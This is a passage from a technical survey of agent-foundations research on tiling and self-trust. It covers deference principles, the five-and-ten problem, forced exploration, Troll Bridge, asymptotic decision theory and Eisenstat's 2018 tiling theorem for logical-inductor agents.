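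A commenter on Payor's post also proposed using probabilities, since a chain of successors might be acceptable if the chance of failure shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next. If it is 0.5 percent in the first generation and halves each time, the total risk stays below 1 percent forever. A constant 1 percent per generation would leave only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 generations. Payor agreed that a realistic agent may want a high probability of safety, but he asked what reason it would have to trust its probabilities on the safety questions that matter. The best answer he knew was logical induction, but he noted that its guarantees allow the probabilities to be bad on any finite number of days. He also thought that whatever works with probabilities could eventually work with proofs.

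Payor was answering the commenter, but his question also applies to Demski's definition. The trustor calculates the expected values from its own beliefs, so a trustor with foolish beliefs can trust a dangerous successor. Proof can fail too, since Bot′ is safe only if T is sound. But the soundness of a theory like Peano arithmetic is a single assumption that nearly all mathematicians accept, whereas an agent's probabilities about its successor could be wrong in many ways. Payor is right that this problem needs an answer, but it is not a strong reason to go back to proofs, because they are rarely available for realistic successors.

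*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an early forum post, is an attempt to find conditions under which expected-utility maximisers tile. It notes that a logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. Philosophers have worked on the related question of how one's own probabilities must relate to someone else's before it makes sense to let that person decide.

### Deferring to a better judge

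Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, use "expert" for anything whose probabilities one should defer to, such as a better-informed person or one's own future self. Let π be the trustor's probabilities, which are known, and let P be the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. The simplest principle is Reflection, a version of which Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984:

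π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q), for every proposition q

If you learn that the expert's probabilities are exactly ρ, you should adopt them. If the forecaster says 70 percent, you say 70 percent.

Reflection fails for a modest expert, meaning one that is uncertain of its own probabilities. Suppose ρ gives only 80 percent to the claim that P = ρ. If you learn that P = ρ, reflection requires you to adopt ρ's 80 percent for that claim, but you are already certain of it. This matters for bounded agents because a logical inductor learns its own current probabilities only to within a small error, so it is modest too.

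Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, gives a more natural example. Three engineers have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. One puts the probability that it is safe at 50 percent, another at 90 percent, and the third, Mil, at 70 percent. Mil was inclined towards the pessimist's reading but raised her estimate out of respect for the optimist, who is more of an expert. She then learns that 70 percent was the right response to the evidence. That means the optimist was wrong, so Mil no longer has a reason to raise her estimate. In Dorst's model she should drop to 60 percent, whereas Reflection would keep her at 70 percent.

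Adam Elga's New Reflection (2013) deals with this by telling the expert what you have learned before you defer to it:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

New Reflection allows for modest experts, but it also lets you defer to a hopeless one. Suppose a program can delete an archive or keep it. Deleting is worth 4 if the archive is a duplicate and −6 if it isn't, and keeping it is worth 0. The program has both sets of files but hasn't had time to compare them, so it assigns a 50 percent probability to the archive being a duplicate. The expected value of deleting is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so if the program has to choose now, it keeps the archive. It could also leave the choice to a later version of itself.

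The table compares two possible successors. The reliable one will give "duplicate" a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The inverted one will give it 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Both use the program's utilities, so they delete the archive when the probability is 0.8 or 0.9, because deleting then has an expected value of 2 or 3. They keep it when the probability is 0.2, because deleting then has an expected value of −4.

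| Who decides | If it is a duplicate | If it is not | Program's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program, now | keeps, 0 | keeps, 0 | 0 |
| Reliable successor | deletes, 4 | keeps, 0 | 2 |
| Inverted successor | keeps, 0 | deletes, −6 | −3 |

The program satisfies New Reflection towards both successors. If the inverted successor learned that its own probability was 0.8, it would conclude that the archive is not a duplicate, and so would the program. But the successor won't learn this before it has to act, and New Reflection places almost no limits on what the program thinks of its successor's judgement in the meantime.

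Dorst's alternative, Trust, uses a threshold instead of an exact value. In its simple form, it requires that

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 70 percent confident, you should be at least 70 percent confident too. When Mil learns that the right answer is at least 70 percent, she rules out only the pessimist, so her estimate can only go up. Learning that it is exactly 70 percent also rules out the optimist, and her estimate can then fall below 70. The full principle applies the same rule after any further supposition p:

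π(q | p and P(q | p) ≥ t) ≥ t

The inverted successor fails even the simple version. If the program learns that this successor gives "duplicate" a probability of at least 0.8, it should conclude that the archive is not a duplicate.

### From deference to delegation

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let it decide for you, whatever the decision. They call this condition Value. If S is the policy of taking whichever option has the highest expected utility by the expert's probabilities, then Value requires

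E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O), for every option O in every decision problem

In 2016 Dorst proved that Trust and Value are equivalent in a restricted class of models, and he later conjectured that they are equivalent in general. He and his co-authors then found a counterexample with three possible worlds, in which a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The trustor gives the worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26 on the bet. The expert has different probabilities in each world and expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so it always takes the bet. This trustor satisfies Trust for every proposition, yet it would rather refuse the bet than let the expert decide.

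The counterexample works because Trust covers only the probabilities of propositions, while the bet depends on a quantity that takes three values. Total Trust extends the principle to all quantities:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and threshold t

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever that estimate turns out to be. Total Trust fails in the counterexample because the trustor expects −0.26 from the bet, despite knowing that the expert always expects at least 0.3.

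Theorem 2.2 of *Deference Done Better* states that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. To see why Value requires Total Trust, suppose that Total Trust fails for some X and t, so that the trustor expects less than t from X even when the expert's estimate is at least t. Now let the expert choose between X and a fixed payment just below t. The expert picks X whenever its estimate is at least t, and in those cases the trustor expects X to be worth less than the payment. So the trustor expects to do better by taking the payment than by letting the expert choose. For the inverted successor, X is the value of deleting the archive, and the fixed payment is the value of keeping it.

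The other direction is easy when there are only two options, X and Y. The expert picks X when its estimate of X − Y is at least 0, and by Total Trust the trustor then also expects X − Y to be at least 0. When the expert picks Y, the same reasoning applies with the options reversed. More than two options require an extra idea. Leaving ties aside, suppose the trustor satisfies Total Trust but expects some fixed option O to do better than S.

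1. At least one set of probabilities that the expert might have must also favour O over S, since otherwise Total Trust would stop the trustor from doing so. The best option by those probabilities must then beat S by at least as much. This can happen because a modest expert is unsure what the expert will pick.
2. Of all the probabilities the expert might have, take the set by which its own best option, B, beats S by the largest margin. Call this margin t, which is greater than 0.
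3. If the expert estimates B − S at t or more, B must be the expert's own best option. Any better option would beat S by more than t, and t was the largest margin.
4. So if the trustor learns that the expert's estimate of B − S is at least t, it knows that the expert picks B. S is then the same as B, and B − S is 0. But Total Trust requires the trustor to expect at least t, which is a contradiction.

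Value has its origins in a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which is usually taken to show that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Suppose that you will learn which of several cases c you are in before you choose. You can then pick the best option for each case, and

Σ π(c) · max_O E_π(O | c) ≥ max_O E_π(O)

because picking the same option in every case is still allowed. If the program could finish comparing the files before it chose, it would delete only duplicates and expect 0.5 × 4 = 2 instead of 0.

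Dorst points out that Good's proof assumes you will know exactly which case you are in, and he gives an example in which you don't. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can be at any of 12 positions. A glimpse tells you where it is to within one position, so if it is at 2, you are left with 1, 2 and 3, all equally likely. You then give probability two-thirds to an odd position, although 2 is even. The same happens at every position, so you know beforehand that you will lose any bet on odd or even that you make after the glimpse. If you could tell exactly which three positions your evidence left open, you would pick the middle one and win. Trust rules out this description of the case, and New Reflection permits it. Value therefore extends Good's idea to reasoners who may be unsure of their own evidence, but they must satisfy Total Trust for the information to be sure to help.

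### Deference and the inductor's self-trust

The inductor's self-trust theorem has nearly the same form as Dorst's simple version of Trust. Conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, the inductor now gives φ a probability of at least about p. Neither Dorst and colleagues nor Demski and colleagues draw the comparison. Payor describes the inductor as moving to probability p when it learns that its later probability is p, which is Reflection.

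The inductor does not satisfy Reflection in general, for much the same reason that Mil doesn't. If the later price of the sentence "my later price will be below 0.5" is exactly 0.5, then the sentence is false. The exact price therefore carries information that was not available to the later inductor when it set the price. For Mil, replacing the exact value with a threshold solves the problem. The inductor also needs the threshold to be softened, because it fails even the simple version of Trust at a sharp threshold.

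Since Trust about propositions does not guarantee Value, it matters whether the inductor's trust extends to other quantities. It does, by Theorem 4.12.3. Take the weight w = Ind_δ(Eₘ(X) > t), which is 0 unless the later estimate of X is above t. Then

Eₙ(X · w) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X) · w) ≳ t · Eₙ(w)

This is Total Trust with a soft threshold. It holds only in the limit and only for families of quantities that an efficient program can write down, while Total Trust covers every quantity at once. Dorst and colleagues also assume finitely many worlds and exact inequalities, so their theorem does not show that an inductor should leave its decisions to its later self.

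Both approaches can justify trust with betting arguments. Dorst and colleagues show that if a reasoner does not value its later opinions, someone can offer it one set of bets now and another later that together guarantee it loses money. A logical inductor trusts itself for a similar reason, because traders could otherwise profit from it, but it is safe only from efficient traders and only in the long run.

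A logical inductor also expects its later probability to equal its present one on average, but value does not require this. In the archive example, the program assigns "duplicate" a probability of 0.5 and expects the reliable successor to assign it 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on average, yet the program is right to let that successor decide. Letting the inverted successor decide would be a mistake, even though its average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the program's own probability.

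### What deference leaves out

Value is about the expert's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues assume that the expert applies them to the trustor's utilities, but a real successor may have different utilities. Suppose the reliable successor cares so much about free disk space that it values deleting a duplicate at 40 instead of 4. If the archive is not a duplicate, the successor still gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.2, and by its own utilities deleting is worth 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 6 = 3.2. It therefore deletes the archive whether or not it is a duplicate. By the program's utilities, always deleting is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is worse than keeping the archive. The program should still defer to the successor's probabilities. But it would gain 3 by replacing the successor's utilities with its own, so it does not trust the successor in Demski's sense.

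The theorem also assumes that the choice does not affect the facts the expert is judging. Dorst makes this assumption to isolate the value of the information itself, and says that whether evidence keeps its value without the assumption is "a messy and difficult question".

In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal successor treats the contents of the closed box as settled, so it takes both boxes, whatever probability it assigns to the closed box being full. The trustor may agree with all the successor's probabilities and still want to change the successor's decision rule. Value does not detect this disagreement because it compares the two choices with the probability of a full box held fixed.

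Demski's inequality can account for both problems, because it measures every outcome by the trustor's utility and lets the probabilities depend on the edit. But the trustor then needs sensible expectations about the results of edits it will never make.

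## Untried actions: why an agent with trustworthy beliefs can still choose badly

The simplest way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to let the inductor estimate the agent's utility given each available action, and then take the action with the highest estimate. If Aₙ is the agent's action on day n and Uₙ is the utility it will receive, its estimate for action a is

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = Eₙ(Uₙ · 1(Aₙ = a)) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a)

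where 1(Aₙ = a) is 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 if it doesn't. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action like a piece of news and asks what else would probably be true if the news were true. All the beliefs in the formula come from a logical inductor, so the self-trust theorem applies to them. The agent can still fail at about the easiest choice there is.

### The five-and-ten problem

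An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. It takes the $5 if its estimate for the $5 is higher, and otherwise it takes the $10. With some logical inductors, this agent settles on the $5. One example is an inductor like the one Garrabrant and colleagues construct, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. The trader deals in conditional contracts. A contract on the $10 pays whatever the agent earns if it takes the $10, and refunds its price otherwise.

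1. The trader uses its wealth to hold the price of the contract on the $5 at about $5, and the price of the contract on the $10 at about zero.
2. The agent reads its estimates off these prices, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5.
3. The price of the contract on the $5 was accurate, so the trader loses nothing on it. The contract on the $10 is void, so everyone who traded in it gets their money back.
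4. The next day the trader is as rich as before and does the same again.

A rival trader may correctly value a $10 bill at $10, but if it buys the second contract, it gets a refund like everyone else. It therefore never becomes rich enough to move the price, and nobody exploits the market because the false price never costs anyone money.

The agent's belief about the $10 is a spurious counterfactual, a false belief about an untaken action that persists because it stops the agent from taking the action. Not every logical inductor behaves like this, and the example relies on a hostile trader with a large fortune. But an inductor's prices are hard to predict in detail, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and the logical induction criterion does not rule this one out.

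Agents that rely on proofs can make the same mistake without any hostile trader. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that searches for a proof of φ, the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. If φ has a proof, the program takes the $5, which makes both halves of φ true, the second because an implication with a false condition is true. This argument also works inside the program's own theory, so the theory proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

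A program that looks for short proofs first and accepts any proof about the consequences of its actions would get this case right, because there is a very short proof that the $10 is worth $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated world, the program may find a spurious proof first.

Adding some doubt about what the agent will do doesn't reliably help either. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that is confident it will take the left path but allows for a small chance that a cosmic ray damages its circuits and sends it right. The agent then judges going right by how well it would do if damaged, when it would probably do other foolish things as well. If it always goes left for that reason, its reasoning is flawed.

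### Dividing by a small probability

Estimates for rare actions are unreliable even when no trader is trying to distort them, because dividing by a small probability magnifies errors, as it does in the self-trust theorem. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and an agent gives a probability of 0.001 to taking action B, which would be worth 0.9. The numerator in the formula should then be 0.0009. If the market prices it at 0.0005, an error of only 0.0004, the agent's estimate for B is 0.0005 / 0.001 = 0.5, and the agent passes up B for an alternative worth 0.6. An error of 0.0004 in the other direction would put the estimate at 1.3, above the highest possible utility.

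A logical inductor guarantees only that such errors shrink to zero in the limit. If the probability of the action also shrinks to zero, the ratio may never become accurate. If the agent becomes certain that it won't take the action, it has to divide by zero and gets no estimate.

The problem is much worse for plans than for single actions. Suppose an agent departs from its usual choice with probability 0.005 at each step. The probability that it departs ten times in a row is about 1 in 10²³, so it would need extremely accurate prices to estimate the value of such a run. A tiling theorem has to cover successors that choose by a different rule, and these may depart from the agent's usual choices at many steps.

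### Forced exploration

The standard fix is to make the agent take every action sometimes. In one version, called epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε, say 1 percent. In another, it takes any action that its inductor assigns a probability below 1 percent. This second version resembles the chicken rule for proof-based agents, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take.

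With exploration, the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, because the contract that the trader held near zero then pays $10. After enough of these losses, the trader runs out of money or gives up, and the agent settles on the $10 except on a small fraction of days. The agent has to actually take the $10. Funding other traders who insist that every action has at least a 1 percent chance of being taken would not be enough, because the contracts are still void on any day the agent takes the $5.

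The obvious problem with making an agent try every action is that some actions are terrible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 forum post, points out that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world. The post prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the harm. That agent might never learn about an action it wrongly considers too dangerous, so a proof that it learns well would need a further assumption, such as that no available action is catastrophic and the agent knows this. A comment on *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals* notes that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, already has a problem with exploration.

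A less obvious drawback is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it on purpose. Suppose each day the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability its inductor assigned to it taking the $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent. An agent that reliably took the $5 would earn about $105 a day.

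An agent that explores 1 percent of the time does not learn this. While it usually takes the $5, it earns $5 + $99 = $104 on a normal day and $10 + $99 = $109 when it explores and takes the $10. The $10 looks better, so the agent takes it more often. Once it usually takes the $10, it earns $10 + $1 = $11 on a normal day and $5 + $1 = $6 when it explores, so the $10 still looks better. The agent ends up with $11 a day, and its estimates are accurate for the situation it is in. *Predictable Exploration* explains that exploration shows an agent only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, and in this example the agent gets the $99 only if it predictably takes the $5.

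*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar limit for reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. Such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Taking the $5 is not ratifiable, because an agent known for taking the $5 would get $5 more by taking the $10.

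The low-probability version of exploration can do even more damage if the predictor is perfect. In one such game, the agent sees whether the closed box is full before it chooses, and the box is full only if the agent would then leave the small sum behind. If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, its inductor would learn that the agent leaves the small sum when the box is full. Its probability for the agent taking the small sum would then fall below 1 percent, and the exploration rule would make the agent take it. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent sees a full box only finitely many times and then only empty ones.

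Exploration also gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it has learned that the $10 is better, but its exploration rule still makes it take the $5 on one day in a hundred. It earns $9.95 a day on average, and a successor without the rule would earn $10. The edit is an improvement by the agent's own estimates, so the rule that made those estimates reliable does not tile.

### Troll Bridge

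*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, shows that these precautions can mislead an agent that reasons logically. In its example, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

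In the version with proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs in PA of each action's value and takes the action with the highest value it can prove. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves φ and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can prove that staying is worth 0. From its source code, it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing is worth 10 or 0.
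3. PA can check that the agent crosses, since this takes only a finite computation. So PA proves that the agent gets −10 and also that it gets 10 or 0, which makes PA inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves φ, φ is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

The agent finds the proof and does not cross. This decision is defensible, because the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's reason is that it is certain the bridge would blow up, which is much harder to defend because it treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

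An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross, even though it could accept a small risk of an explosion for a good chance of 10. Suppose it maximises expected utility, except that it crosses at once if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses under that exception. If there were a proof that crossing is worth −10, maximising expected utility would never lead the agent to cross. It could cross only under the exception, and the bridge would blow up. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing is worth −10. The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss, even if an explosion were worth −0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10.

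For an exploring agent built on a logical inductor, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof for this case, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a 2017 post, sketches one for a related agent. Suppose there is a proof that crossing on day n is worth −10. Traders can then make risk-free profits by betting on the proved claim, so the agent's estimate for crossing drops to about −10. From then on it crosses only as an experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge when it does. So for large enough n, a proof of the claim would make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent may have crossed safely for years, earning 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing except as an experiment.

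A reinforcement learner that never reasons about proofs can also end up never crossing if a troll punishes its experiments, but only if it starts out pessimistic. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses, gets the reward of 10, and keeps crossing, whereas the logical agent gets stuck whatever its starting beliefs.

One commenter thought it sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, so it must be inconsistent, so it had better not cross. A reply in the same discussion compares the choice to a chess move. A player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. If the player assumes from the start that only a lunatic would make the move, and that a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly, any unusual move looks like a blunder. The reply is strongest against the probabilistic agent, which gives up a likely gain of 10 to avoid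 a negligible loss.

One way to get the agent across the bridge is to use a variant of logical induction that limits how many bets a trader can place. The agent might then disbelieve a proof that the bridge will explode, which breaks the step from "there is a proof" to "it is true". *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that this is unprincipled, because ignoring a proof leaves traders a guaranteed profit and the troll is the only reason to ignore it.

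Another way is to give the agent separate beliefs about what would happen if it acted, which need not follow from what it can prove. The agent could then prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect 10 from crossing, so the Löbian argument would fail. But the same post argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose separate beliefs differ from its ordinary conditional estimates. It therefore proposes that the two should agree in real situations and differ only in hypothetical ones, such as when the agent supposes that a proof exists. The post does not construct an agent that works this way.

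### A fact the agent would rather not use

The first obstacle is that an agent gets no evidence about actions it doesn't take. A second remains even if the agent's estimates are good. Suppose a fact b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent knows b when it chooses between the bills. A predictor with far more computing power doesn't know b, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. If b is 1, the agent receives an extra $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

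| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0, the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that chooses after learning b takes the $10 every time. If b is 0, there is no bonus to win, so it takes the larger bill. If b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. But before learning b, the agent would pay to commit itself to taking the $5 when b is 0. If it can edit its successor to do this, it will, so its way of choosing does not tile.

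This situation also arises in ordinary life. People sometimes behave the same way whether or not they have a secret, as poker players constantly do, and accept being slightly worse off because otherwise their behaviour would give the secret away.

Updateless decision theory is a known remedy in ordinary probability theory. The agent goes back to its prior (its probabilities before it learned b) and picks the policy that looked best then. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its earlier prices come from less computation and may be inaccurate on many matters besides b.

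### Two attempted repairs

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses earlier prices anyway. To act on day n, the agent first runs its inductor only to a much earlier day f(n) and picks a policy, which is a program that reads the later prices and outputs an action. It then runs the inductor to day n and takes the action the policy outputs. If b is too hard to compute by day f(n), the early inductor gives b = 1 a probability of one half, so the agent compares $57.50 with $10 and picks the better policy. The agent explores among policies, so it also learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. Because a more powerful predictor can foresee this early exploration, the agent learns what happens when it follows a policy predictably.

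The method depends heavily on the choice of f. If f(n) is too early, an inductor with foolish beliefs picks the policy. If it is too late, the inductor has already learned the fact that it should ignore. The post offers no principle for choosing f and calls the method "just a dirty trick". It also concludes that the method fails Troll Bridge, because the early stage eventually finds the Löbian proof however slowly f(n) grows.

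The post's claims about tiling are also tentative. A policy that would otherwise replace itself with an equally fast one could instead look up the inductor's beliefs about what that other policy would do, and do it, so some consistency result seems likely. But the agent would have locked in its policy early, and such a result would not show that it could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to change itself.

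An agent using asymptotic decision theory instead tries to learn what its strategies lead to. It starts with a finite list of functions that each assign a payoff to any strategy. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) explains, the agent puts its own program into each function and keeps the functions whose output matches the payoff it expects to receive in reality. It then picks the remaining function that offers the highest payoff and plays the best strategy according to that function. If the actual payoff is lower than predicted, the function becomes less likely to pass the test next time, so the agent learns without taking random actions.

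This helps when a predictor has less computing time than the agent. Suppose the first action pays $1,000 and the second pays nothing. Whichever action the agent takes, the predictor adds $1,000,000 times the probability it assigned to the agent taking the second. The predictor is too weak to predict when an exploring agent will explore, so the agent learns that the first action always pays $1,000 more and ends up with only $1,000. An agent that uses the right function sees that a strategy of always taking the second action earns $1,000,000, and adopts it.

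However, the list has to be finite. Suppose it contained, for every n, a function that predicts a button will give n electric shocks and then a reward on every later press. The agent would keep pressing a button that only ever gave shocks, because after any number of shocks, some function in the list would still predict a reward on the next press.

Even with a short list, it has been hard to establish how well the agent does. The main example was the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argued that two of these agents crash, because each picks a function according to which the other will anticipate that it is going straight, and swerve. The 2018 write-up replied that repeated crashes would show that this function is false. It also gave a counterexample to the original paper's theorem that the agent does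 at least as well as every strategy available to it. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reported that the agents still sometimes crash, because they switch unpredictably between two functions that both pass the test.

That post repairs the test by weighting each error by the probability that the agent picks the function in question. A conditional estimate can be far off only if its condition is improbable, and then the error gets almost no weight. With the new test, the agent's average shortfall against an agent that knew the true function goes to zero. But the theorem assumes that the true function is on the list and passes the tests. The post calls this the hard part and doesn't prove it for a list that grows over time.

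### Rewriting oneself

Editing one's own source code is the extreme case of an untried action. Demski's test of trust depends on the trustor's estimate for each available edit. If an agent has never edited its code, its contracts about those edits have always been void. A rich trader could then hold the estimated value of every edit near zero, and the agent would trust its successor, however bad, for the same reason it took the $5.

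The opposite mistake, overestimating an action, is more dangerous. An agent that overestimates a bill takes it, sees what it gets, and corrects its estimate. But if the agent overestimates an edit to its own code, the edited program sees the result, and it may lack the ability to recognise the mistake or the motivation to undo it.

To explore, the agent would have to rewrite itself at random from time to time, which could do catastrophic and irreversible damage. It would also learn about the effects of random edits, when it needs to know about deliberate ones. Troll Bridge suggests that even after a long record of good results, an agent may reject a sound choice because of a Löbian proof that only a broken agent would make it. A tiling proof therefore cannot assume that the trustor's estimates for edits are reasonable just because its other beliefs are.

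### Utility as a function of actions

One solution is to give the agent an explicit function that takes a sequence of actions and returns a utility. The agent then estimates what the function returns for taking the $10, rather than what it would earn conditional on taking the $10. That mathematical question has an answer whichever bill the agent takes. The deductive process eventually settles it, so a trader that prices the $10 at zero loses money even if the agent never takes the $10. The agent doesn't have to divide by the probability of an action or experiment. It can also compute what the other choice would have paid on past days. On Troll Bridge, the agent learns to cross.

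In asymptotic decision theory, the agent tries to learn such a function. Here the designer supplies it, which assumes away the problem of working out what the agent's actions lead to. The function also takes only actions as input. If the world contains a predictor, its guess about the agent is part of the function and stays the same when the agent puts in a different action. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes therefore always yields more, so the agent learns to take both, as causal decision theory recommends.

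The 2018 write-up describes a worse case, in which a predictor works out which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. The agent values one of the boxes at $10 because it is pretty. It settles into choosing each box about half the time, in a pattern it cannot predict. When it puts either box into the function, it expects about $500, yet it earns only about $5 on average because it always takes the box without the money. If the predictor kept simulating the old program after the agent rewrote itself, the agent would gain from almost any rewrite. Eisenstat's 2018 tiling theorem uses an explicit utility function, and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that the theorem has to assume there are no Newcomb-like problems.

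## Eisenstat's 2018 theorem for logical inductors

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling theorem for an agent that chooses its actions with a logical inductor. Alex Appel, who posts on alignment forums as Diffractor, wrote up the proof and listed the obstacles it does not resolve. Under one strong assumption, the agent comes to expect that its own choices over the next few turns will do at least as well as any script it could follow instead. This partly extends the inductor's trust in its later beliefs to its later choices.

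### The agent and its utility function

On each of infinitely many turns, the agent takes action 0 or 1. The designer supplies a function U that gives every infinite sequence of actions a utility between 0 and 1, so the agent can ask what U returns for an action it never takes.

U has to be computable and continuous. Continuity means that a long enough opening stretch of actions settles the utility to within any margin you like. Writing a(t) for the action on turn t, a simple example is

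U = a(1)/2 + a(2)/4 + a(3)/8 + …

After ten actions, everything that follows can change this utility by at most 1/1024. The theorem does not apply to the agent in the procrastination paradox, which wants a button pressed and doesn't care when, because its utility can still turn out to be 0 or 1 however long it has waited.

Eisenstat also modifies the inductor slightly, giving every trader the list of the agent's past actions. Traders need the list because they have to bet on sentences about U with those actions filled in, and the algorithm that chooses the actions is too slow for any efficient trader to run. Without the list, traders couldn't tell which of more than a billion possible histories had occurred after 30 turns.

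Because U takes only actions as input, the agent follows causal decision theory, and the theorem doesn't cover problems like Newcomb's, where an agent has the most obvious reasons to rewrite itself. Appel contrasts this with two other forms of utility. If the utility is an unknown number and the agent conditions on its own action, the result is evidential decision theory. Asymptotic decision theory and policy selection correspond to a utility function over whole policies.

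### Why the utility has to be rescaled

Because U is continuous, each turn matters less than the last. In the example, the action on turn 20 is worth about one millionth. The inductor's estimates for taking 0 and taking 1 therefore approach each other, as do its estimates for any two ways of continuing. In the limit, even an agent that always took 0, the worst possible policy, would expect to gain nothing by switching. A tiling theorem stated in terms of U would therefore be trivially true of every agent.

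Eisenstat's theorem therefore uses a score that magnifies the differences as time passes. Let δ(t) be an upper bound, which an efficient program can compute, on how much the utility can still change from turn t onwards. Let h be the list of actions before turn t, and let A stand for "whatever the agent goes on to do". The score of a continuation y is

V(h, y) = ( U(h, y) − U(h, A) + δ(t) ) / 2δ(t)

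The agent's own continuation always scores ½. Better continuations score more, worse ones score less, and every score lies between 0 and 1. In the example we can take δ(t) = 2/2ᵗ. If the agent always takes 1, then switching to 0 for a single turn scores ¼, whichever turn it is. The bound has to be reasonably tight, because with δ(t) = 1/t the scores in this example would all approach ½ and the theorem would again be trivial.

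Appel's printed formula differs from this one in two ways, both of which look like slips. It subtracts in the opposite order, which would give worse actions higher scores. It also lets the baseline change with the later actions of the continuation under test, so the last comparison in the proof would not follow.

The rule for choosing is simple. On turn t the agent takes 0 if

Eₜ V(h, 0, A) ≥ Eₜ V(h, 1, A)

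and otherwise it takes 1. It compares the two actions on the understanding that it will go back to making its own choices on the next turn.

### "I act" and "I take this action"

The agent can describe its next move as "I act", which leaves the action open, or by naming the digit it will in fact choose, 0 or 1, written ⟨a(t)⟩. Both descriptions pick out the same action, but an inductor can assign them different values because it may be uncertain which digit the agent will choose.

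The theorem assumes that these values agree in the limit, even if the recent past had gone differently. Let x be any stretch of up to c actions that replaces the agent's most recent ones, and let h now be the record before that stretch. The assumption is that

Eₜ V(h, x, A) ≈ Eₜ V(h, x, ⟨a(t)⟩, A)

for every such x, where a(t) is the action the agent would take after that altered past. The number c is fixed in advance, so there are about 2ᶜ of these conditions, and the write-up also requires an efficiently computable bound on how quickly each gap closes. In Appel's illustration, if the agent's best action has an expected utility of 0.7, then acting in general must have an expected utility of 0.7 too, even just after c steps that the agent would not have chosen.

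To see why altered pasts matter, suppose that an agent always leaves a gate shut, which scores 0.5. Opening the gate and walking through would score 0.7, and opening it without walking through would score 0.3. The agent knows these scores, but it has never opened the gate and mistakenly believes that it would stand still after doing so. It therefore values opening the gate at 0.3 and leaves it shut. A script that reads "open, walk through" looks better to the agent than its own judgement, so it would hand control to the script for two turns. The assumption rules this out because walking through is the agent's best action once the gate is open, so "I act" must be worth 0.7 there as well, and the agent opens the gate itself.

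The assumption is plausible in most environments for the past that actually happened. If the inductor priced "I act" below the action the agent was about to take, a trader could buy "I act", sell the action, and profit when the agent acted. The assumption is less plausible for altered pasts, because an inductor can be badly wrong about situations it avoids. Appel describes the assumption as one of limited competence off-policy, meaning in situations that the agent's own rule would not lead to.

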